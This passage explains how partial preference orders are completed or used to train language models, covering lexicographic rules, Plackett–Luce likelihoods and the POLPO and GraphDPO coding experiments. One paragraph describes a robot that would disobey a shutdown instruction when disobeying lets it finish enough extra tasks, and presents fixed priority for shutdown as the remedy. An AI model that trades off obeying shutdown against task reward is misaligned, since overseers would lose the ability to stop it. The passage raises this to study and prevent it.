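If the options have scores on several criteria, a developer can combine them into a weighted sum. This assumes that a point on one criterion is worth a fixed number of points on another. As long as every weight is positive, an option that Pareto-dominates another gets a higher total.

In the running example, we can score each response by its position in each judge's ranking, with 5 points for first place. If the first judge has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are 2 + 3w for a, 1 + 3w for b, 5 − 2w for c, 4 − 2w for d and 3 − 2w for e.

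| Weight on the first judge | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a ≻ b |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ e ≻ b |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ e |
| Above 0.8 | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e |

The weights produce only five of the ten extensions, apart from ties at the boundaries. The winner depends only on whether w is above 0.6, so a developer can be unsure of the exact weight and still know which response comes first.

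A lexicographic rule, which puts the criteria in a fixed order of priority, assumes that no advantage on a lower criterion can make up for any disadvantage on a higher one. The rule respects dominance because a dominating option is better on the first criterion where the two options differ.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used such a rule to create training data for legal question answering. Four language models answered each of 100 questions about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, six times, with a different set of retrieved passages each time. Another model labelled the 2,400 answers on four criteria. If the passages contained the evidence needed, the researchers compared two answers first on whether they attempted the question, then on faithfulness to the passages, then on correctness and then on completeness.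 If the evidence was missing, they compared only whether the answers attempted the question, and ranked declining above attempting.

Under this order of priorities, for example, an answer that the passages fully support but that reaches the wrong legal conclusion ranks above a correct answer with one unsupported side claim. Pareto dominance would leave the two answers unranked, and a developer who put correctness first would reverse their order.

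The rule left 2,380 of 3,600 comparisons tied, and Franzone and colleagues discarded these and kept the other 1,220. When they relabelled the answers with other judge models, 91.7 percent of the pairs kept their direction and 1.2 percent reversed. This supports the labels but does not test the order of the criteria, which stayed the same. Training on the pairs raised accuracy on the resulting benchmark by up to 25.6 percentage points. Because the benchmark follows the same order, this gain measures agreement with that order.

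Benavoli and colleagues recommend giving shutdown instructions a fixed priority. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for obeying such an instruction and 3 for each task it completes. It will obey if disobeying would let it finish three more tasks, but disobey if it could finish four more. An infinite bonus for obeying would fix this, but then the robot could no longer compare two ways of obeying, since both would have infinite value. Ranking obedience first and tasks second avoids both problems. Benavoli and colleagues admit that the approach suits vaguer rules less well. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" could never drive to fetch a coffee.

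People often ignore small differences on an important criterion. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) includes this in a method that learns several rewards and their order of priority from comparisons. If the difference between two options on one reward doesn't exceed a learned threshold, the next reward decides. This is a realistic model of choices, but it may not produce a ranking. For example, three options could score (0, 2), (0.8, 1) and (1.6, 0) on two rewards, with a threshold of 1 on the first reward. The first option then beats the second and the second beats the third, both on the second reward, but the third beats the first on the first reward.

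### Cautious completion

Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler (2010) studied how an agent can complete its preferences when it is unsure of the probabilities. The agent starts with a partial order in which one option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability distribution the agent considers possible. The complete ranking must keep these comparisons. It must also be cautious, placing an uncertain option above a certain one only if the partial order ranks the uncertain option at least as high. They proved that, given their other axioms, the agent must rank options by their lowest expected utility across those distributions.

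Suppose a bet yields 10 points with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Its expected value is between 3 and 6, so the partial order does not rank it against a guaranteed 4 points. The cautious ranking uses the lowest expected value, 3, so it places the guaranteed 4 points above the bet.

Developers can apply the same idea to judges or criteria by ranking each response by its lowest score. With the two judges' points, c scores 3, a and d score 2, and b and e score 1. This ranking keeps all the known comparisons, but worst-case scoring can tie two responses even when one dominates the other, as when one has scores of 5 and 1 and the other has 4 and 1. Comparing the next-worst scores would break that tie. Worst-case scoring also assumes that a 3 from one judge means the same as a 3 from another. This problem doesn't arise in the 2010 theorem, where only the probabilities vary and the utility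 function is fixed.

The best rule depends on why the pairs are open. If nobody has asked about a pair and we have no other information, mean position is a reasonable guess, and a new label can correct it. If criteria conflict, there is no missing answer to guess. Weights and priorities are then useful because they make the developer's value judgement explicit, so others can object to it. Caution makes most sense when a bad result for one judge, or on one criterion, would be much worse than a missed improvement.

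### Conclusions that need no choice

Some conclusions hold whichever extension the developer chooses. In 2005, Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced possible and necessary winners for elections with incomplete ballots. A possible winner wins in at least one completion of the ballots, and a necessary winner wins in all of them.

For a single finite partial order, where the top option wins, possible and necessary winners are easy to find. The possible winners are exactly the maximal options, and an option is a necessary winner if it is the only maximal one. A program can find them by checking which options have never lost a comparison. In the running example, a and c are possible winners and there is no necessary winner. The developer can still reject b, d and e without deciding any open pair.

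The data also limit the other positions. The best possible position of an option x is one more than the number of options known to be better. Its worst possible position is n minus the number known to be worse, since an extension can put everything else above it.

| Response | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 5 |
| c | 1 | 3 |
| d | 2 | 4 |
| e | 3 | 5 |

Response c is in the top three of every extension, so a developer who wants to keep three responses can include c without further labels.

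Partial knowledge of the weights can rule out more options. If the developer knows only that the first judge deserves a weight of at least 0.7, then option a wins for every permitted weight. Linear programming can quickly test whether an option wins for some weights or for all of them. There may be fewer options that win for some weights than undominated options. For example, the compromise response from the previous section, with 0.4 for both safety and helpfulness, is undominated but loses under every weighting.

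The problem becomes harder when several judges each submit a partial order and a voting rule combines their completed rankings. Under the Borda count, a program can still find necessary winners quickly. It tests whether a rival y can overtake x by completing each judge's order in the way that most favours y over x and adding up the points. If no rival can, x is a necessary winner. Suppose three judges rank x ≻ y ≻ z and a fourth has said only that y ≻ z. The first three give x 6 points and y 3, and the fourth can add at most 2 to y, so x wins wherever the fourth judge ranks it.

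Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved that finding possible winners under the Borda count is NP-complete. A single set of completions must put x ahead of all its rivals, and moving one rival down may move another up. The difficulty depends on the voting rule. If only first places count, possible winners are easy to find. Under Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats by majority, even checking for a necessary winner is coNP-complete, so a fast general method is just as unlikely. A developer with only a few responses to each prompt can still often solve these problems exactly.

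These tests also show which labels the developer still needs. In the running example, comparing a with c is enough to identify the best response, even though three or four other pairs remain unranked.

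## Can a model be trained without choosing one ranking?

A developer who never gets a ranking of a and c can still train on the four rankings the judges did supply. The training target can be the partial order itself, and a model can satisfy that target with any linear extension of the order. Alternatively, the developer can learn a separate score for each criterion and decide later how to weigh the criteria.

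### The probability of a partial order

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to full rankings. It builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight w = exp(s), where s is its score. For three responses,

P(x ≻ y ≻ z) = w_x/(w_x + w_y + w_z) × w_y/(w_y + w_z).

A random ranking respects a partial order if it is one of the order's linear extensions. Only one ranking can occur at a time, so the probability of respecting the partial order is the sum of the probabilities of all its linear extensions. Ao Liu and colleagues used this probability as the likelihood in 2019 to learn from partial preferences, and Yamashita and colleagues use it to train language models.

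Take the three programs from the first section, where program 1 improves on program 3 and program 2 is open against both. Write W for w₁ + w₂ + w₃. The three extensions have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 | w₁/W × w₂/(w₂ + w₃) |
| 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 | w₁/W × w₃/(w₂ + w₃) |
| 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 | w₂/W × w₁/(w₁ + w₃) |

The first two add up to w₁/W, and adding the third gives

w₁/W × (1 + w₂/(w₁ + w₃)) = w₁/(w₁ + w₃).

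The weight of program 2 cancels, which leaves the Bradley–Terry probability that program 1 beats program 3. Training therefore raises program 1's score relative to program 3's and has no direct effect on program 2's score.

We can also picture the model as a race. Each response has an independent, exponentially distributed finishing time with rate w, and the order of finishing is the ranking. Whether program 1 finishes before program 3 does not depend on program 2.

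In the running example, a ≻ b and c ≻ d ≻ e involve different runners, so the two events are independent and the likelihood is

w_a/(w_a + w_b) × w_c/(w_c + w_d + w_e) × w_d/(w_d + w_e).

No term compares a or b with c, d or e.

The fitted scores rank all five responses, even though the training target contains no completion of the partial order. If every score starts at zero and gradient ascent on the log-likelihood takes one small step, the scores change in proportion to 1/2 for a, −1/2 for b, 2/3 for c, 1/6 for d and −5/6 for e. The resulting ranking is c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e, the same one that ordinary Bradley–Terry training produced.

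### Exact computation for small groups

If all n responses have equal scores, every ranking is equally likely and the likelihood is e(P)/n!, or 1/12 for the running example. Multiplying this likelihood by n! gives e(P), the number of linear extensions. Counting linear extensions is #P-complete, so computing the likelihood exactly is #P-hard in general.

For small groups, Yamashita and colleagues compute it with a weighted version of the table for counting extensions. Let H(R) be the probability that the model ranks a set R of remaining responses without violating a known comparison. For the empty set it is 1, and otherwise

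H(R) = the sum, over all maximal m in R, of (w_m / total weight of R) × H(R without m).

The total weight includes responses that are not maximal. The model could pick one of those next and violate a comparison, and the likelihood is the probability that this never happens. If we divided by the weight of the maximal responses alone, H would always equal 1 and training would have nothing to improve.

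The program first splits the group of responses wherever everything in one part beats everything in the next, and handles each part separately. It processes all subsets of a part together on a graphics processor. With eight responses per prompt, this loss took 26 to 203 milliseconds longer per training update than a standard alternative, in updates lasting one to six minutes. With sixteen responses, the extra time was at most 417 milliseconds. The experiments limited any part that needs the table of subsets to 16 responses, so they do not show that the method could handle hundreds of responses to one prompt.

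### Adding up local comparisons

A developer can avoid the exponential table by replacing the joint probability with smaller pieces. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, do this in a method called GraphDPO. For each response i that beats at least one other, the loss contains the term

−log( w_i / (w_i + total weight of the responses that i beats) ),

and the method averages these terms. The cost grows at most with the number of known comparisons, so large groups present no difficulty.

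In the running example, the terms for a, c and d are the three factors of the full likelihood. This happens whenever no response has more than one other directly above it. Otherwise, the methods differ. The table gives the probability that each method assigns to the known comparisons when all scores are equal. For a method with several factors, this is their product. The last column uses the ordinary pairwise loss, with one factor for each ranked pair.

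| Known comparisons | Full likelihood | GraphDPO | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2 both beat 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a ≻ b and c ≻ d ≻ e | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/16 |

In the first row, multiplying the probabilities for separate pairs gives too small a number because the comparisons are not independent. If response 1 has beaten response 2, it probably finished early, which makes it more likely to have beaten response 3 as well.

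None of the three losses has a term for an open pair, so any of them can train a model without choosing one ranking. If the full likelihood has an advantage over the other two, it must come from treating the known comparisons jointly. Yamashita and colleagues report that, in their coding experiments, the full likelihood and GraphDPO's loss differed in about 80 to 90 percent of the groups that contained any comparison.

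### Training on test results

Yamashita and colleagues propose partial-order likelihood policy optimization (POLPO). In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and automatic checks record which requirements each response meets. POLPO uses Pareto dominance to turn these records into a partial order, then adjusts the model to make that order more probable. It scores each response as DPO does, with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the initial model. If the responses to a prompt yield only one comparison, the loss is the DPO loss.

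The main alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each response a scalar reward and makes responses with above-average rewards in their group more likely. In GRPO-All, the reward is 1 if a response passes every check and 0 otherwise, while in GRPO-Rate it is the share of checks passed. DPO-Pareto applies the separate-pairs loss to the same Pareto comparisons as POLPO.

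POLPO-Rate is the most informative control. It keeps POLPO's likelihood but ranks responses by the share of checks they pass, so only responses with equal shares are left unranked. Under POLPO-Rate, a program that passes tests one and two beats a program that passes only test three, although neither dominates the other. Any difference in results between POLPO and POLPO-Rate comes from these added comparisons.

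### FizzBuzz

The first experiment used FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". A small model filled in three branches of the program. Each branch had a divisor between 2 and M and one of the three words, and the program used the first branch that matched. Each number from 1 to 60 was a test. With M = 60, there are about 5.5 million possible programs, and two of them are correct.

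Yamashita and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds on up to 512,000 sampled programs. They counted a run as successful if the probability of writing a correct program reached 90 percent. The table gives the number of successful runs out of five.

| Divisors | M | POLPO | POLPO-Rate | GRPO-Rate | GRPO-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
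| 3 and 5 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 and 7 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 and 11 | 60 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

POLPO succeeded every time, after 82,000 to 100,000 programs on average. GRPO-All works when the model is likely to find a correct program by chance, but it received almost no signal in the largest search space.

The case of 3 and 11 shows how ranking by pass rate can mislead. The only multiple of both up to 60 is 33. A program that handles multiples of 3 and multiples of 11 but omits the combined case passes 59 of the 60 tests. A program that handles 33 and the multiples of 3 but omits the other multiples of 11 passes 56. Pass rate ranks the second program lower, even though it handles the combined case that the first one lacks. Pareto dominance leaves the two unranked because each passes a test that the other fails.

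After 153,600 programs, the model trained with GRPO-Rate passed 98.07 percent of the tests on average but had a 0.03 percent chance of passing the test for 33. The model trained with POLPO had a 99.28 percent chance of passing that test. The exercise suits POLPO because one rare test decides success, but it isolates one way an arbitrary completion of the partial order can do harm.

### Programming benchmarks

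The advantage is smaller on real programming problems. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with three tests each. Yamashita and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on 374 of its problems and tested them on 500 others. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds, in percent. "All" is the share of problems for which the program passes every test, and "average" is the mean share of tests passed.

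| Method | 0.6B, all | 0.6B, average | 4B, all | 4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 34.4 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| GRPO-All | 41.5 ± 1.0 | 47.0 ± 1.2 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 0.9 |
| GRPO-Rate | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 48.6 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 0.5 | 71.2 ± 0.7 |
| GraphDPO | 41.3 ± 1.4 | 47.4 ± 1.0 | 65.9 ± 1.0 | 69.9 ± 1.6 |
| DPO-Pareto | 39.7 ± 2.3 | 45.8 ± 2.1 | 66.3 ± 0.8 | 71.1 ± 1.0 |
| POLPO-Rate | 42.0 ± 1.9 | 48.5 ± 1.8 | 67.4 ± 2.1 | 71.9 ± 2.0 |
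| POLPO | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 52.4 ± 1.0 | 67.9 ± 0.8 | 75.5 ± 0.6 |

POLPO has the highest mean in every column, and it also beat five other baselines, including three that normalise rewards differently from GRPO. With the smaller model, its solve rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than POLPO-Rate's. With the larger model, the gap was 0.5 points, or fewer than three problems out of 500, which is well within the spread between seeds.

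The gap over POLPO-Rate is clearer in the larger model's average share of tests passed, at 3.6 points, but the comparisons alone don't easily explain it. At most about 3 percent of that model's training groups contained two programs with different results where neither dominated the other. In all the other groups, ranking by pass rate gives the same comparisons as ranking by Pareto dominance. Small early differences could have compounded, since each model trains on its own responses. With three seeds, chance could also account for part of the gap.

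Two more controls tested whether POLPO needs both its likelihood and its Pareto comparisons. POLPO-All kept the likelihood but compared only fully correct programs with the rest, and GRPO-Pareto used the Pareto comparisons in GRPO's update. Neither beat ordinary GRPO. However, both reused GRPO's learning rate, while POLPO's was 2.5 to 5 times as high and had been selected for it in a validation test. The controls might have done better with learning rates tuned for them.

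APPS Introductory, a harder set with 1,000 test problems, has more tests per problem and more real conflicts between partial solutions. In APPS and another dataset, AceCode, about 14 to 23 percent of training groups contained an order that was not simply a ranking with ties. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with POLPO solved 25.9 percent of the APPS problems, compared with 24.3 percent for the best alternative and 20.5 percent before training. This result comes from a single seed, and the limited number of test problems alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

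After training on AceCode, again with one seed, POLPO tied for first on the original tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, and led by three problems on a stricter version of those tests. On a 378-problem version of MBPP, it led by seven problems on the original tests and five on the stricter ones.

### Instructions with several requirements

A prompt may ask for a particular format, a word limit and no commas, and a program can check each requirement separately. Yamashita and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets of such prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and three seeds. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which the response met every requirement.

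| Method | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.1 | 57.3 |
| GRPO-All | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 88.3 ± 0.2 |
| GRPO-Rate | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |
| GraphDPO | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 89.7 ± 0.8 |
| DPO-Pareto | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 0.4 |
| POLPO | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 0.7 |

On IFM5, all three methods that use Pareto comparisons did better than the scalar rewards. POLPO beat DPO-Pareto by only 0.3 points overall, and DPO-Pareto did better on prompts with one or four requirements. A developer could therefore get nearly all of the benefit on this dataset from ordinary pairwise training that leaves out the open pairs. But on MBPP, DPO-Pareto did worse than GRPO-Rate, so the joint likelihood seems to matter more for some tasks than for others.

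In a third test, MathIF, the model had to solve a math problem and follow one to three instructions. Without a reasoning phase, the POLPO-trained model followed all the instructions in 81.4 percent of cases and solved 26.9 percent of the problems. The model trained with GRPO-All followed all the instructions in 55.7 percent of cases and solved 31.4 percent of the problems. The POLPO model did both in 21.4 percent of cases and the GRPO-All model in 20.2 percent, a difference of five examples out of 420.

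Training can settle a trade-off even when the training target leaves it out. Pareto dominance does not specify how to weigh mathematics against obedience, yet the two models ended up at different points on that trade-off. One possible reason is that improvements in formatting are easier to find during training, so they supply more of the comparisons.

### Limits of the partial-order likelihood

If no response in a group dominates another, the group's likelihood is 1 whatever the scores are, so it provides no training signal. For example, if one program passes only the first three tests and another passes only the fourth, POLPO has no preference to train on, while a pass-rate reward favours the first. Such groups made up at most about 1 percent of the coding data, but they could be common where requirements conflict more often. Yamashita and colleagues suggest finding ways to sample responses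 that produce more comparisons.

Training with this likelihood can also change the probability of an open response. In the three-program example, the likelihood does not directly raise or lower the probability of program 2, but all responses share the same network, so an update for programs 1 and 3 can change it in either direction. The trained policy still assigns every response a score, and those scores order the open pairs.

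All of these tasks also have an undisputed goal. A response that passes every check dominates any that fails one, so conflicts occur only between partial solutions. The experiments therefore test whether a partial order is a good guide towards an agreed goal. The two judges in the running example have no such goal, since none of the five responses is both judges' favourite.

### When the open pairs are ties

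GraphDPO used layers instead of a general partial order in its experiments. Liu and colleagues put all responses with the same share of passed tests in one layer and ranked each layer above the next. Under this ranking, program 1 beats the other two programs, even though it fails the only test that program 2 passes. Liu and colleagues leave orders that do not form layers to future work.

Their results do give evidence about arbitrary tie-breaking. One of their baselines, PRO, applies the Plackett–Luce model to a complete ranking, so it must put tied responses in some order. All methods used eight responses per prompt and models with 4 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent for runs without the optional step of adding a verified solution to each group.

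| Benchmark | PRO | GraphDPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 92.4 ± 0.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 87.4 ± 0.2 |
| APPS (programming) | 68.8 ± 0.4 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |

Responses on the two mathematics benchmarks are either correct or incorrect, so each open pair contains two correct responses or two incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues attribute PRO's lower accuracy to ranking these pairs, which adds comparisons with no basis in the data. The two losses also combine comparisons differently, so the added comparisons may not explain the whole gap. SWEPO, another method that learns from groups of responses, reached 91.3 percent on GSM8K. Because the open pairs are close to real ties, the experiment provides little evidence about responses with different strengths.

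### Several utilities instead of one

Giving each response several scores can leave a pair unranked when the scores disagree about which response is better. The economist Efe Ok showed in 2002 that, under suitable conditions, a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences exactly, with x preferred to y only if all the functions agree. Aumann's single utility function preserved every preference, but it also ranked options that the preferences left unranked.

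Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok extended the result in 2004 to choices under uncertainty. Suppose a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness. Then there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. For a finite partial order, the smallest number of functions needed is the order dimension, which is two for the running example.

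These theorems guarantee that the functions exist, but a developer who has only comparisons still has to find them. Drago and colleagues study how far that is possible with an expert who may answer "incomparable" as well as naming a winner or a tie.

Research on human choice gives some support for the extra label. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted. In a 2022 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than one with complete preferences.

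### A Bradley–Terry model with four answers

The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each alternative d utilities, one for each criterion. Let δ₁, …, δ_d be the first alternative's advantages over the second. Each label gets a score:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| Second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γD + β |

D is the square root of the sum of squared differences between each δ and the mean δ. It is zero if the advantages are the same on every criterion and grows as they diverge. The constants α and β represent how readily the expert uses the last two labels, and γ represents the expert's sensitivity to conflict. The probability of a label is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all four exponentiated scores. If there is only one criterion and the last two labels are removed, this is the ordinary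 Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the first alternative is 2 points better on one criterion and 2 points worse on the other, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0. The advantages add up to zero, so both preference labels score 0. D is √8, or 2.83. The exponentiated scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92, so the probability of "incomparable" is 16.92/20.57, or about 82 percent. The table compares this with other cases for the same constants.

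| Advantages | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 4.9% | 4.9% | 8.0% | 82.3% |
| (0, 0) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| (1, 1) | 47.4% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 17.4% |
| (4, 0.5) | 41.0% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 51.4% |

The first three rows behave as intended. In the last row, the first alternative is better on both criteria, but the most probable label is "incomparable". This happens because D measures how much the advantages differ and ignores whether they have opposite signs. Drago and colleagues show that keeping γ below a certain limit, about 0.71 for two criteria, prevents this. With γ = 0.7, the probabilities in the last row become 56 percent for "first better" and 33 percent for "incomparable". For four or more criteria, no value of γ both prevents this problem and meets their basic requirements.

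### Why the extra label makes fitting harder

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores. On a convex curve, any point that small changes cannot improve is the best point overall. Drago and colleagues prove that the loss is not convex for any model of this kind with two or more criteria. Their theorem covers every formula that makes preference most probable when one alternative is far better on all criteria, equality most probable when the alternatives do not differ, and incomparability most probable when each alternative is far better on a different criterion.

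The table shows that the loss for an "incomparable" label is not convex. The label has a probability of 82 percent at (2, −2) and, by symmetry, at (−2, 2), but only 21.5 percent halfway between them, at (0, 0). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.20 at both ends and 1.54 in the middle, whereas a convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

The label "incomparable" shows that the criteria conflict, but not which alternative is better on which criterion. Training can settle on an assignment that suits some pairs and be unable to reach a better one without first making the fit worse. For such a result, Drago and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that is proportional to how often the expert answers "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data. For two criteria and a fixed number of features, they describe an efficient way to find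 the best fit by solving many convex problems. They leave the three-criteria case open.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Even a perfect fit to unlimited data does not determine the utilities. Suppose the advantages in one pair are (5, 1) and γ is 0.6. The advantages add up to 6, and γD is 1.70. If the advantages were (7, −1) and γ were 0.3, the sum and γD would be the same, and so would all four label probabilities. Doubling each advantage's distance from the mean of its pair and halving γ leaves the label probabilities unchanged for every pair at once. The labels alone therefore cannot distinguish the first version, in which one alternative dominates, from the second, in which the criteria conflict.

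A developer who knows an upper limit for γ can deal with this by fixing γ at or above its true value. The learned utilities then understate the conflicts. With two criteria, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned utilities is also best for some weighting of the true ones, but the developer may miss policies that suit more extreme weightings. The developer also cannot tell from the labels which learned utility is safety and which is speed.

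With three or more criteria, the learned utilities may be mixtures of the real ones, because the label probabilities depend only on the sum of the advantages and on D, and infinitely many rotations leave both unchanged. Drago and colleagues can still guarantee good trade-offs near equal weights. With three criteria, the guarantee weakens as the weights become less equal. With more than three, they describe what they can identify as vacuous.

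Comparisons determine the sum of the utilities, which is a scalar reward that ranks every pair. To learn more reliably than this sum allows, a developer can ask judges about each criterion separately, as some projects do for helpfulness and harmlessness. This takes more of their time but supplies the information that a single overall label lacks.

### The choice that remains

A vector of utilities can leave a and c unranked until someone has to choose between them. To train one policy, the developer still has to combine the utilities, for example with the weights from the previous section, which determine whether a or c ranks higher.

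The developer can instead train several policies with different reward weights and let users choose between them. Another method, Vector Policy Optimization, trains a model to produce sets of responses that specialise in different trade-offs, for a later search to pick from. Users who disagree can then receive different answers, though each has to understand the trade-off well enough to choose.

Averages can hide part of that choice. Suppose two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on safety and helpfulness, and a compromise scores (0.4, 0.4). A weighted sum never ranks the compromise first. A policy that chooses each extreme half the time averages 0.5 on both criteria, which is better than the compromise, but a user who asks once gets either a safe but unhelpful answer or a helpful but unsafe one.

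POLPO leaves less for a user to decide. Its policy is an ordinary language model that assigns a probability to every response, and at the lowest sampling temperature it returns a single answer. If that answer is c, it may be that nobody chose c over a, and the output doesn't show that the preference order left the two unranked.
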